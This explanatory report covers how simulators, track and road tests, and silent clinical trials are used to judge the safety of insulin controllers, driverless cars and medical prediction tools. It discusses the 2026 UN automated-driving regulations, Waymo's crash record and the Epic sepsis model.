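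*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists rigid modelling of exercise and limited handling of fat and protein in meals as remaining gaps in the simulator. It also classes the simulator's validation as purely in silico, which overlooks the comparison with 24 patients. Another gap is that virtual patients in the original simulator don't forget doses or misjudge the carbohydrates in a meal. *Type 1 diabetes patient decision simulator for in silico testing* (Vettoretti, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2018) addresses part of this by connecting the body model to models of how patients monitor their glucose and decide on treatment. Chatbot developers face the same difficulty when they use actors or language models to play patients.

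### Controllers that learn from virtual patients

Researchers have also trained controllers through reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. For insulin, the reward is usually higher the closer glucose stays to the safe range. The software needs a lot of practice and makes bad decisions early on, so training it from scratch on patients would be unethical.

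Huang and colleagues describe a study by Fox and colleagues that used more than 2.1 million hours (about 240 years) of data from 30 simulated patients. The learned controller cut total time in low glucose by 99.8%, but Huang and colleagues judge that this and similar controllers lack safety-oriented design and are not ready for clinical use.

Their own controller, published in January 2026, combines reinforcement learning with prediction. A neural network learns to forecast glucose from the data the controller produces while it practises. Before each dose, the system simulates several sequences of actions and rejects any it expects to push glucose below 54 mg/dL. It picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward, or switches to a simple safety controller if every option looks unsafe. In the simulator, adults spent 72.51% of the time in range, 2.54% more than with a baseline controller,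 and severe highs and lows did not become more common.

These results have a circularity problem because the researchers developed and evaluated the controller on the same simulator. For example, a controller trained on the 2008 version might have learned to give large doses after meals, because insulin in that version did not become more powerful as glucose fell. A test on the same version would have scored those doses well, but they could have caused dangerously low glucose in real patients.

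*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes the simulator as 13 differential equations with 36 parameters for each virtual patient. If developers train a controller on some patients and test it on others, they can find out whether it has merely adapted to particular parameter values. But the simulator uses the same equations for every patient, so this test can't reveal whether the controller depends on a mistake in them.

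The safety check in the 2026 controller has the same weakness. Its forecasts come from a network trained on simulated data, so if the simulator understates how fast glucose falls, the forecasts probably will too. The controller and its safety check could then be wrong at the same time. Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to generate training data for rare emergencies such as severe lows, because real data on them are the hardest to collect. However, the 2008 simulator was wrong about these emergencies.

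Conventional controllers can also rely on a simulator's quirks, since developers designed the 2008 controller entirely in simulation. But a learned controller has far more opportunity to exploit those quirks because it adjusts itself over years of simulated practice, and its rules are harder for an engineer to inspect.

Developers can reduce the problem by testing on a simulator with different equations, such as the virtual population with an exercise model in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. If a controller does well on one simulator and badly on another, it may depend on an assumption built into only one of them. Success on both is better evidence, although simulators built from similar physiology may share errors. A learned controller would still have to go through supervised trials in people, as the earlier controllers did.

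### How regulators judge a computer model

A regulator can judge a simulator for a particular use without deciding whether it is accurate in general. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards "risk-informed credibility assessment", in which the evidence needed depends on the model's intended use. ICH M15, an international guideline on models in drug development, takes this approach, and regulators ask similar questions about driving simulators.

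The developer first states the question that the model will help to answer and the model's exact role, known as its context of use. The regulator then considers how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. If both are high, the developer needs stronger evidence, including checks that the software solves its equations correctly and comparisons with real measurements. These measurements must come from conditions close enough to the intended use. For instance, a good match after breakfast is weak evidence that the model will be accurate when a patient goes for a run.

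In April 2008, the FDA had to decide whether a controller was safe enough to try on adults in a clinic. Its decision relied almost entirely on the simulator, which made sense because doctors would be present and could give glucose if the controller made a mistake. The same simulations would have been poor grounds for sending a child home with the device, because a mistake at night could go unnoticed for hours.

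A developer of a learned controller would also have to disclose which simulator and virtual patients were used to train the controller. A simulator validated on single meals is not enough to support a month of use at home, however many months the developer simulates. Balmus and colleagues point out that simulated trials also leave out missed doses, dosing errors and other medicines, so a developer needs evidence on these from people who use the device.

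## Simulation, track and road tests for driverless cars

After simulation, developers of driverless cars can test them on the road with a supervisor behind the wheel, much as developers of insulin controllers could run a small supervised trial in a clinic. But deaths are so rare per mile that even years of supervised driving would reveal little about how often the cars would kill someone.

### How many miles would be enough?

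In their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the rate for US traffic. That rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The calculation is the rule of three with miles as the trials. If *F* is the death rate per mile and *C* the required confidence, the number of miles is

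*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*) = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Safe cars would often fail this test as well. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and cars twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Cars would have to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers to have an 80% chance of passing. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

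Measuring the death rate takes even more driving than putting a limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. Developers will also have changed the software many times by then, and miles driven with an old version are evidence about the new one only if the changes didn't affect how it handles dangerous situations.

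Injuries are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would support the equivalent claim. But injuries are a surrogate outcome for deaths. A car might avoid most low-speed collisions in town and still handle a stationary lorry on a motorway worse than a person would.

### Making crashes common in simulation

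Simulation lets developers skip the uneventful miles. They usually start with a catalogue of scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a cyclist emerging from behind a bus, and vary the speeds, distances and weather in each. Wimmer distinguishes between using real traffic scenarios unchanged and modifying them. An unchanged recording is realistic until the car under test does something the original driver didn't. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind it will drive through it, unless testers replace that car with a simulated one that reacts.

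Developers can also test their software on reconstructions of real crashes. In a 2021 study, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and reduced the severity of another 10%. In most of the rest, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind.

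Those results suggest that the software doesn't repeat fatal human mistakes. However, humans had caused every crash in the set, so the study couldn't measure how often the software would cause a crash that no human driver would.

Neither a catalogue nor a set of old crashes gives a crash rate by itself, because testers have chosen dangerous cases on purpose. They can correct for this with a method called importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulation. Testers run *n* simulated encounters and record *c* = 1 for a crash and *c* = 0 otherwise. The estimated crash rate is

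(1/*n*) × Σ *c*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

Each crash therefore counts for less the more the testers exaggerated the situation that led to it.

Suppose that one in 10,000 encounters with another car is a dangerously close cut-in. Testers raise the share to one in two and run 1,000 encounters. The car crashes in 20 of the 500 cut-ins and in none of the 500 ordinary encounters. Testers weight each crash by the real share of cut-ins divided by the test share, or 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is therefore 20 × 0.0002/1,000, or four crashes per million encounters. At the real share of cut-ins, testers would have needed about five million encounters to see 20 crashes.

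The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. The 500 ordinary encounters without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 0.6% in ordinary traffic, 1,500 times the estimate. One crash among them would have had a weight of almost 2 and raised the estimate from four per million to about 2,000 per million. The estimate also depends on *p*. If close cut-ins actually happen once in 2,000 encounters, the true rate is five times the estimate. And if testers never thought to include a situation, *q* is zero there and the estimate omits its crashes.

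Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan sped up simulated testing in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to drive mostly as people do, but to make a dangerous manoeuvre when that was likely to be informative. To make the training feasible, they removed the moments that had no bearing on safety and joined up the rest. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. The team also drove a real car on test tracks in Michigan while its software reacted to virtual traffic.

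This important technical advance speeds up estimates of the crash rate in simulated traffic, but it can't make that traffic more accurate. Researchers have also produced many methods that are hard to combine. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a critical review, describes some that reproduce traffic statistics and others that search for extreme situations, and concludes that the field still has no unified approach to evaluating these systems.

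### From the track to driverless operation

Simulation can show how the software responds to a very large number of situations that somebody has described. In its guidance on testing highly automated driving, the University of York considers simulation less suited to arguing that a car will cope with triggers nobody has identified. It concludes that some tests with a real vehicle will always be necessary, partly because developers have to validate the simulation itself.

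On a closed track, developers find out whether real brakes, tyres and sensors behave as the simulator predicted. They can send a dummy pedestrian into the road at a precise moment and repeat the same test the next day. But few unexpected things happen on a track, and the tests don't capture how real pedestrians sometimes behave, such as waving a car through or changing their minds halfway across.

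Driving on public roads with a safety driver adds roadworks, odd road markings and other people's bad driving to the test. But whenever the safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done.

Road-test results can also depend on a proxy, because when a safety driver intervenes, developers use simulation to estimate what would have happened otherwise. In 2020, Waymo published data on 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers and 65,000 miles driven without anyone at the wheel. It counted 47 collisions and other contacts, but most of them (29) happened only in simulation, after a safety driver had intervened on the road.

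Driverless operation removes that uncertainty. It also tests whether the car and remote staff can handle situations that a safety driver used to cover, such as a passenger leaving a door open or a police officer needing to move the car. This is the first stage at which developers can observe the crash rate of the system they mean to deploy, though only in the cities, weather and hours they have chosen.

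### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk.

There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for parties to a 1998 treaty, including the United States. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of such a regulation, and must give its reasons if it can't. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose parties recognise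 each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the text on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. The regulation therefore can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

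The rules make the safety case a legal requirement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its taxi gives way to pedestrians at unlit crossings. It would break this claim into detecting the pedestrian, predicting where she will walk and stopping in time, and attach test results to each part. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case their "center of gravity".

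The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and handling risks throughout a vehicle's life. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report on their performance and fit them with data recorders.

Evidence for the safety case comes from virtual, track and real-world tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, written by a company that sells testing software, quotes the main provisions. Manufacturers must include nominal situations (ordinary driving), critical situations (prompt action is needed to avoid a crash or make it less severe) and failures (something in the system breaks). They must explain how they chose scenarios and which measures and targets they used to decide that the tests covered the car's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to operate). Assessors then judge whether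 the combined coverage of the virtual, track and real-world tests is "sufficient to support the ADS [automated driving system] safety case claims".

Manufacturers can sensibly combine simulation and track results, because a simulator can run thousands of pedestrian encounters that a track can't supply, and a track can test the real brakes in the rain. This only works if the results are evidence about the same claim. For example, if a car makes a thousand simulated stops on dry asphalt and ten real stops on wet asphalt, only the ten real stops should count as tests of wet braking.

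Countries are still negotiating guidance on how to apply these provisions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises several proposals that the European Commission made in April. Under one, assessors would consider coverage in terms of the operating environment, the car's skills, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, since none of these is enough by itself. Another covers how manufacturers choose scenarios, including ones where the car must fall back to a safe state. It encourages them to justify the number they ran, but removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. That is a pity, because a manufacturer could give a plausible reason for doing 30 runs without admitting that 30 runs without a failure are weak evidence of safety. For tests involving people, a separate proposal encourages manufacturers to show statistical calculations of sample size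 and to recruit participants who aren't all engineers.

### How a manufacturer shows that its simulator is credible

London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, describes what the draft required of manufacturers that rely on simulation. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Manufacturers must document:

- what each set of simulation tools is suitable for, and its limitations
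- the assumptions behind it and the sources of uncertainty
- estimates of numerical error
- comparisons with real tests, with an explanation of any discrepancies.

UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a June amendment, put the duty to record each toolchain's scope and limitations in a separate paragraph. The EU's 2022 regulation already had similar criteria, and the European Commission's *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2024) has an appendix on assessing virtual toolchains.

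Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its car stops for pedestrians on wet roads. It brakes a real car from 50 km/h on a wet track and runs the same stop in the simulator. The real car stops in 20 metres and the simulated one in 18. The manufacturer traces the difference to the tyre model, corrects the model and repeats the comparison at other speeds. It then states the range of conditions over which the simulator and the real car agree. It shouldn't use the simulator for icy roads if it has never compared the two on ice.

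The manufacturer would have to validate the simulated camera separately. London divides the problem into the environment (such as fog and lighting), the objects in the scene (including how their materials reflect light), and the sensor that records them. Simulated pedestrians need checking too, because pedestrians who always looked before crossing would make any car seem safer than it is.

Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering society, treats these as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly. Under proposed guidance from UNECE, the UN body responsible for the rules, assessors could vary the starting conditions or the weather to check whether the manufacturer's reported results were representative. This helps guard against manufacturers tuning their cars to a fixed list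 of scenarios.

However, another proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors run confirmatory tests virtually, within the limits of the toolchain. If they use the manufacturer's simulator, they could catch a misreported result, but an error in the tyre model would affect their runs too. Assessors who doubt the simulator need to test a real car on a track.

### Rules without fixed pass marks

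The UN rules set no minimum fidelity for a simulator and no number of scenarios a car must pass. The omission was deliberate, according to the record of a March 2026 session reproduced on the page for UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

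A fixed list of tests would not suit every driverless vehicle, because a slow shuttle on a university campus and a lorry on a motorway need very different tests. It would also give manufacturers an incentive to train their systems for the listed tests. London points out that a simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it, which makes it hard to set one threshold for every product.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supported adopting the global regulation but wanted firmer criteria for results and more freedom over methods. It objected that the draft had no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so manufacturers could face demands for more testing without knowing when they had done enough. It also said that nobody can yet measure the performance of a "competent and careful human driver" well enough to use it as a standard.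 It called the rules on simulator credibility too prescriptive because some cover the qualifications of individual staff.

The industry has an interest in a test it knows how to pass, but its point about benchmarks is fair, because without a benchmark the outcome depends on the assessor's skill and strictness. This matters especially under Regulation 185, because countries that recognise each other's approvals may have to accept a car that a more lenient authority has approved.

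A sensible compromise would be to let manufacturers propose their own targets but require them to do so before the tests and to state the failure rate each target could detect. For instance, a manufacturer might commit to 3,000 varied encounters with cyclists and explain why ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% is good enough for its safety claim about cyclists. Regulation 185 already requires the safety case to include targets for coverage, so this would be a modest extension.

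Some details are still unsettled. A British paper dated 30 September 2026, included in a later list on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Japan has raised concerns about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Engineers can find it difficult to reproduce such a system's decisions or trace the cause of a crash, and a safety case that divides a claim into detection, prediction and braking may have no separate parts to test. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the vote on the guidance is due in March 2027, which may be after Regulation 185 has taken effect.

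Because the tests before launch depend so much on judgement, much of the safety assessment has to happen through monitoring afterwards. Crashes are rare, so researchers are looking for earlier warning signs. A European Commission presentation from October reports tests of several such signs on a data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to help engineers decide which recordings to examine, but it doesn't show that a fleet with fewer close approaches will have fewer deaths.

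In the United States, safety cases are still voluntary. NHTSA is consulting on new voluntary guidance until July 2027. But it requires companies to report certain incidents involving automated vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) has proposed extending those requirements in a streamlined form. These reports let outsiders check what companies publish about themselves.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has published more evidence about driverless operation than any competitor. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. By September 2025, Waymo had reached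 127 million driverless miles and reported a reduction of about 90% in serious-injury crashes on its safety website.

These figures fit the simulated crashes from Chandler reasonably well. The simulations suggested that the software would avoid starting crashes and that other drivers would cause many of the rest. Kai Williams, a journalist at the newsletter *Understanding AI*, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from six months of 2025 and found that the Waymo car had been stationary in 24 of them. This match doesn't properly validate the simulator, though. To do that, Waymo would have had to predict a crash rate for particular streets before launch, publish the prediction and then compare it with the actual rate.

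The comparison with human drivers also has limits. Waymo's own staff did the analysis. Waymo must report even small collisions, but people often don't report minor crashes to the police, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. The human drivers included drunk people and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Beating them is worthwhile, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The 56.7 million miles also excluded motorways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

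Insurance data avoid the problem of unreported crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. These claims cover only cases where someone tries to hold the car's side responsible. Still, two kinds of data point to a large reduction in injuries, and flaws in the comparison seem unlikely to explain all of it.

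The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 127 million miles of driving would lead to about 1.4 deaths. Waymo cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by then, and other drivers appear to have caused both. If we count those two deaths, Waymo would need to reach about 580 million miles without another to show that its rate was no worse than the human one. If we exclude them, we should also exclude blameless drivers from the human rate, which lowers the rate Waymo has to match.

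Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that it is too early to draw conclusions about deaths. He and William Widen also argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a good average isn't enough, however many miles it is based on, because a car could reduce crashes overall while breaking important safety rules or putting more risk on a vulnerable group.

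### The school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it while the bus's red lights were flashing and children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses since the school year began.

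Nobody was hurt, so none of these incidents would have counted in Waymo's injury figures. They were also foreseeable, and a scenario catalogue for American streets would be expected to include a stopped school bus. The Atlanta incident suggests how a car could pass a test of that scenario and still fail on the road. According to Waymo, the car was leaving a driveway that the bus partly blocked, and neither the bus's lights nor its stop sign was visible from the car's angle. A simulated car approaching from behind on a straight road would have a clear view of both. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would also have counted the Atlanta incident as a success.

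After Waymo updated its software, the Austin district reported at least five more violations. Waymo presumably tested the update before releasing it, and if so, its tests missed the problem twice. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update their software again.

A power cut in San Francisco that month exposed a different gap. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. When lights failed across much of the city, so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and cars blocked junctions while they waited. Repeatedly testing one car at a dark junction would not have revealed this, because the queue formed only when hundreds of cars needed help at the same time.

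## Prediction tools tried on live cases before anyone relies on them

Hospitals can test a prediction tool by running it on current patients, hiding its predictions from staff and later comparing them with what happened. The hidden predictions can't affect patients, so nobody has to interrupt the test as a safety driver does in a road test.

In a *silent trial*, a prediction tool is tried on live cases before anyone relies on it. The patients, staff and data are real, but the tool's output has no consequences. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for this, including shadow trial and silent evaluation.

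### How a silent trial works

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that predicts which patients on a ward will need intensive care within 24 hours.

The developers first lock the model so that nobody can change its inputs, parameters or alert threshold during the trial. Engineers then connect it to the hospital's live records. This is a harder test than one on old records. An old file may list a blood result under nine o'clock, when the nurse took the sample, even though a technician entered it at noon, so a retrospective test could give the model the result three hours early.

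The tool saves each prediction, with the time it was made, where the treating staff can't see it. The staff care for patients as usual. Once the 24 hours have passed, researchers check the predictions against the record of who went to intensive care.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends checking much more than accuracy at this stage. For the intensive care tool, the checks might look like this:

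| Check | What researchers measure | A problem they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether predictions match outcomes | The tool misses half the patients who go to intensive care |
| Calibration | Whether predicted risks match actual frequencies | Of 100 patients given a 20% risk, only five deteriorate |
| Missing data | How often an input is absent | The tool has no blood results to work with at weekends |
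| Delay | Time from measurement to prediction | The warning comes after the patient has already moved |
| Alert load | Alerts per shift, and the share that are right | A nurse would get 40 alerts a shift, 38 of them false |
| Subgroups | The same results by age, sex, ethnicity and so on | The tool works badly for patients over 80 |

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. A tool that guesses at random has an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on where the hospital sets the alert threshold, so the hospital can't use it to work out how many alerts to expect.

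### A kidney model that flagged everyone

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant with a swollen kidney will need surgery or the swelling will go away by itself. Doctors usually find out by repeating the ultrasound every few months for several years, sometimes with painful tests in between.

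One team had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. Its model for predicting which kidneys needed surgery had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of those scans. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on 523 new scans while the doctors worked without seeing its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

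The researchers first suspected that differences between the patients were to blame. Those in the silent trial were younger (35 weeks on average instead of 61), and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. The first test couldn't have revealed this, because the random fifth came from the same set of JPEGs as the training images.

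The team had found this fix by studying the silent trial's data, so 0.85 wasn't a fair estimate of how the model would do on new patients. They retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans. The AUC in that trial was 0.91 with age and side included, and 0.92 with the images alone.

The model was still far from ready to decide who needs surgery. It flagged 97% of the obstructed kidneys but also 46% of the others, so only about one in five flagged scans came from a kidney that surgeons later operated on. The subgroup results are also weaker than they look. Kwong and colleagues report that the model found all the obstructed kidneys in girls, but there were only six such scans. Even if all six were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses would be 39%. They also write that the model correctly cleared more than half of the unobstructed kidneys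 in every subgroup, but their figure for left-sided swelling is 48%.

The outcome measure is also imperfect, because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, and the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. A model could score well by learning when Toronto's surgeons tend to operate.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that the team could have saved time by comparing the old and new data before the trial. They are probably right about the file format. But developers can only compare features they think of, and this team thought of age first. A silent trial can expose differences that nobody thought to check.

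### Trials that stop short of outcomes

Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues published a scoping review of silent trials in *Nature Health* in 2026. They found huge variation in how researchers run the trials and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials reported measures of little clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines yet, but Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote both this review and the Toronto paper, leads a project to develop some and wants silent trials to become mandatory. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence from this stage as "conceptually unsettled".

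A chest X-ray study shows how broad the label can be. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a commercial tool run in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. One author worked for the tool's maker. The tool can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to choose which should move an X-ray to the front of the radiologist's queue.

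Over two months in 2024, the tool processed 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested. It would have prioritised 21.6% of them using the 32 abnormalities that the clinicians finally chose, and 37.9% using the longest list they considered. A department can use these figures to plan its workload, and could only have obtained them by running the tool on ordinary referrals.

But the researchers didn't follow these patients to find out who had cancer. They assumed that 1% did, and took the tool's detection rate of 95.9% from a separate set of 1,282 older X-rays from people with confirmed lung cancer. From these figures, they calculated that a patient the tool didn't prioritise had a 99.95% chance of not having a detectable cancer. At a cancer rate of 1%, that chance would be 99% even if the tool never flagged anybody. The older set also included only X-rays on which a radiologist had already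 noted something abnormal, so the study couldn't show whether the tool catches cancers that radiologists miss.

Bramley and colleagues explain that a short shadow run doesn't allow long-term follow-up. Their method is a sensible way to choose settings, but it provides much weaker evidence about missed cancers than a trial that waits for the diagnoses.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test run by people other than the developer on patients from elsewhere. They found that the model was poor at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, and that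 its risk scores were badly calibrated. Results from later studies varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs, which measure how well a model separates the two groups, from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model had looked better in the developer's own tests partly because its inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the order raises the patient's score. In old records this looks like a successful prediction, but on the ward the tool would be warning the doctor about something she had just acted on.

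In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

This is an improvement, but the tool still produces many false alarms. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected.

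The 60% figure also excludes some of the sickest patients. The tool isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the tool caught about 42% of all cases.

In this study, the new version's alerts were visible and the old version ran silently. This complicates the comparison because patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient could then count as a correct prediction. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient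 care. A hospital that adopts a tool without a silent trial may not be able to run one easily afterwards.

By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organizations still used the first.

### What a silent trial can't show

In a silent trial, nobody acts on the tool's output, so researchers learn nothing about what people would do with it. Nurses might ignore the alerts after a week of false ones. Doctors might trust the tool too much and stop checking patients it hasn't flagged. People can also misuse correct information, as they sometimes do with sound advice from a chatbot.

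An accurate tool may do very little good. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 patients in a hospital will develop sepsis and a tool flags 32 of them in time. A silent trial would measure only those 32 detections, which would be an excellent result. But doctors have already started treating 24 of the 32 patients. They act on the alert for four of the other eight, and earlier treatment saves one of those four. The benefit of the tool is one life, minus any harm from unnecessary antibiotics and time spent on false alarms.

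Existing treatment can also make a tool look worse than it is. If a nurse notices that a flagged patient is getting worse and prevents a cardiac arrest, the researchers will record the prediction as a false alarm, because they can't tell this patient apart from one who was never in danger.

A harmful model can also seem very accurate. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients they expect to die, those patients do die, just as a model that has learned the same pattern would predict. Using the model could then deny treatment to people who would have benefited.

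Some outcomes are also missing altogether. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that screen electrocardiograms, which are cheap recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for structural heart disease. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, so researchers know the right answer only for patients whose doctors ordered one. The tool would be most valuable for the other patients, but a silent trial that relies on routine care would have no outcomes for them.

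A randomized trial of the tool in use deals with most of these problems. Researchers randomly choose which patients' doctors see the predictions, then compare how the two groups of patients fare. The comparison captures the effects of over-reliance and ignored alerts, and accounts for treatment that would have happened anyway. Doctors who see alerts for some patients may start treating others differently, so researchers often randomize whole wards or hospitals instead. In a randomized trial published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested a sepsis warning system in an emergency department. The aim was to get antibiotics to patients sooner, which is itself a surrogate outcome for survival.

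Randomized trials are expensive, and they expose patients to the tool's mistakes. If the Toronto team had gone straight to one, doctors would have received a recommendation to operate on every child. In the review of heart-rhythm drugs, the silent trial is the third of six stages. It follows tests on old data from other places and times, and comes before small studies with clinicians, a randomized trial and finally monitoring in use.

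### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's city government went through similar stages with a model for screening welfare applications. Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

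In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's initial review. Officials wanted fewer investigations, a higher success rate and no bias against vulnerable groups. They had good reason to worry about bias, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

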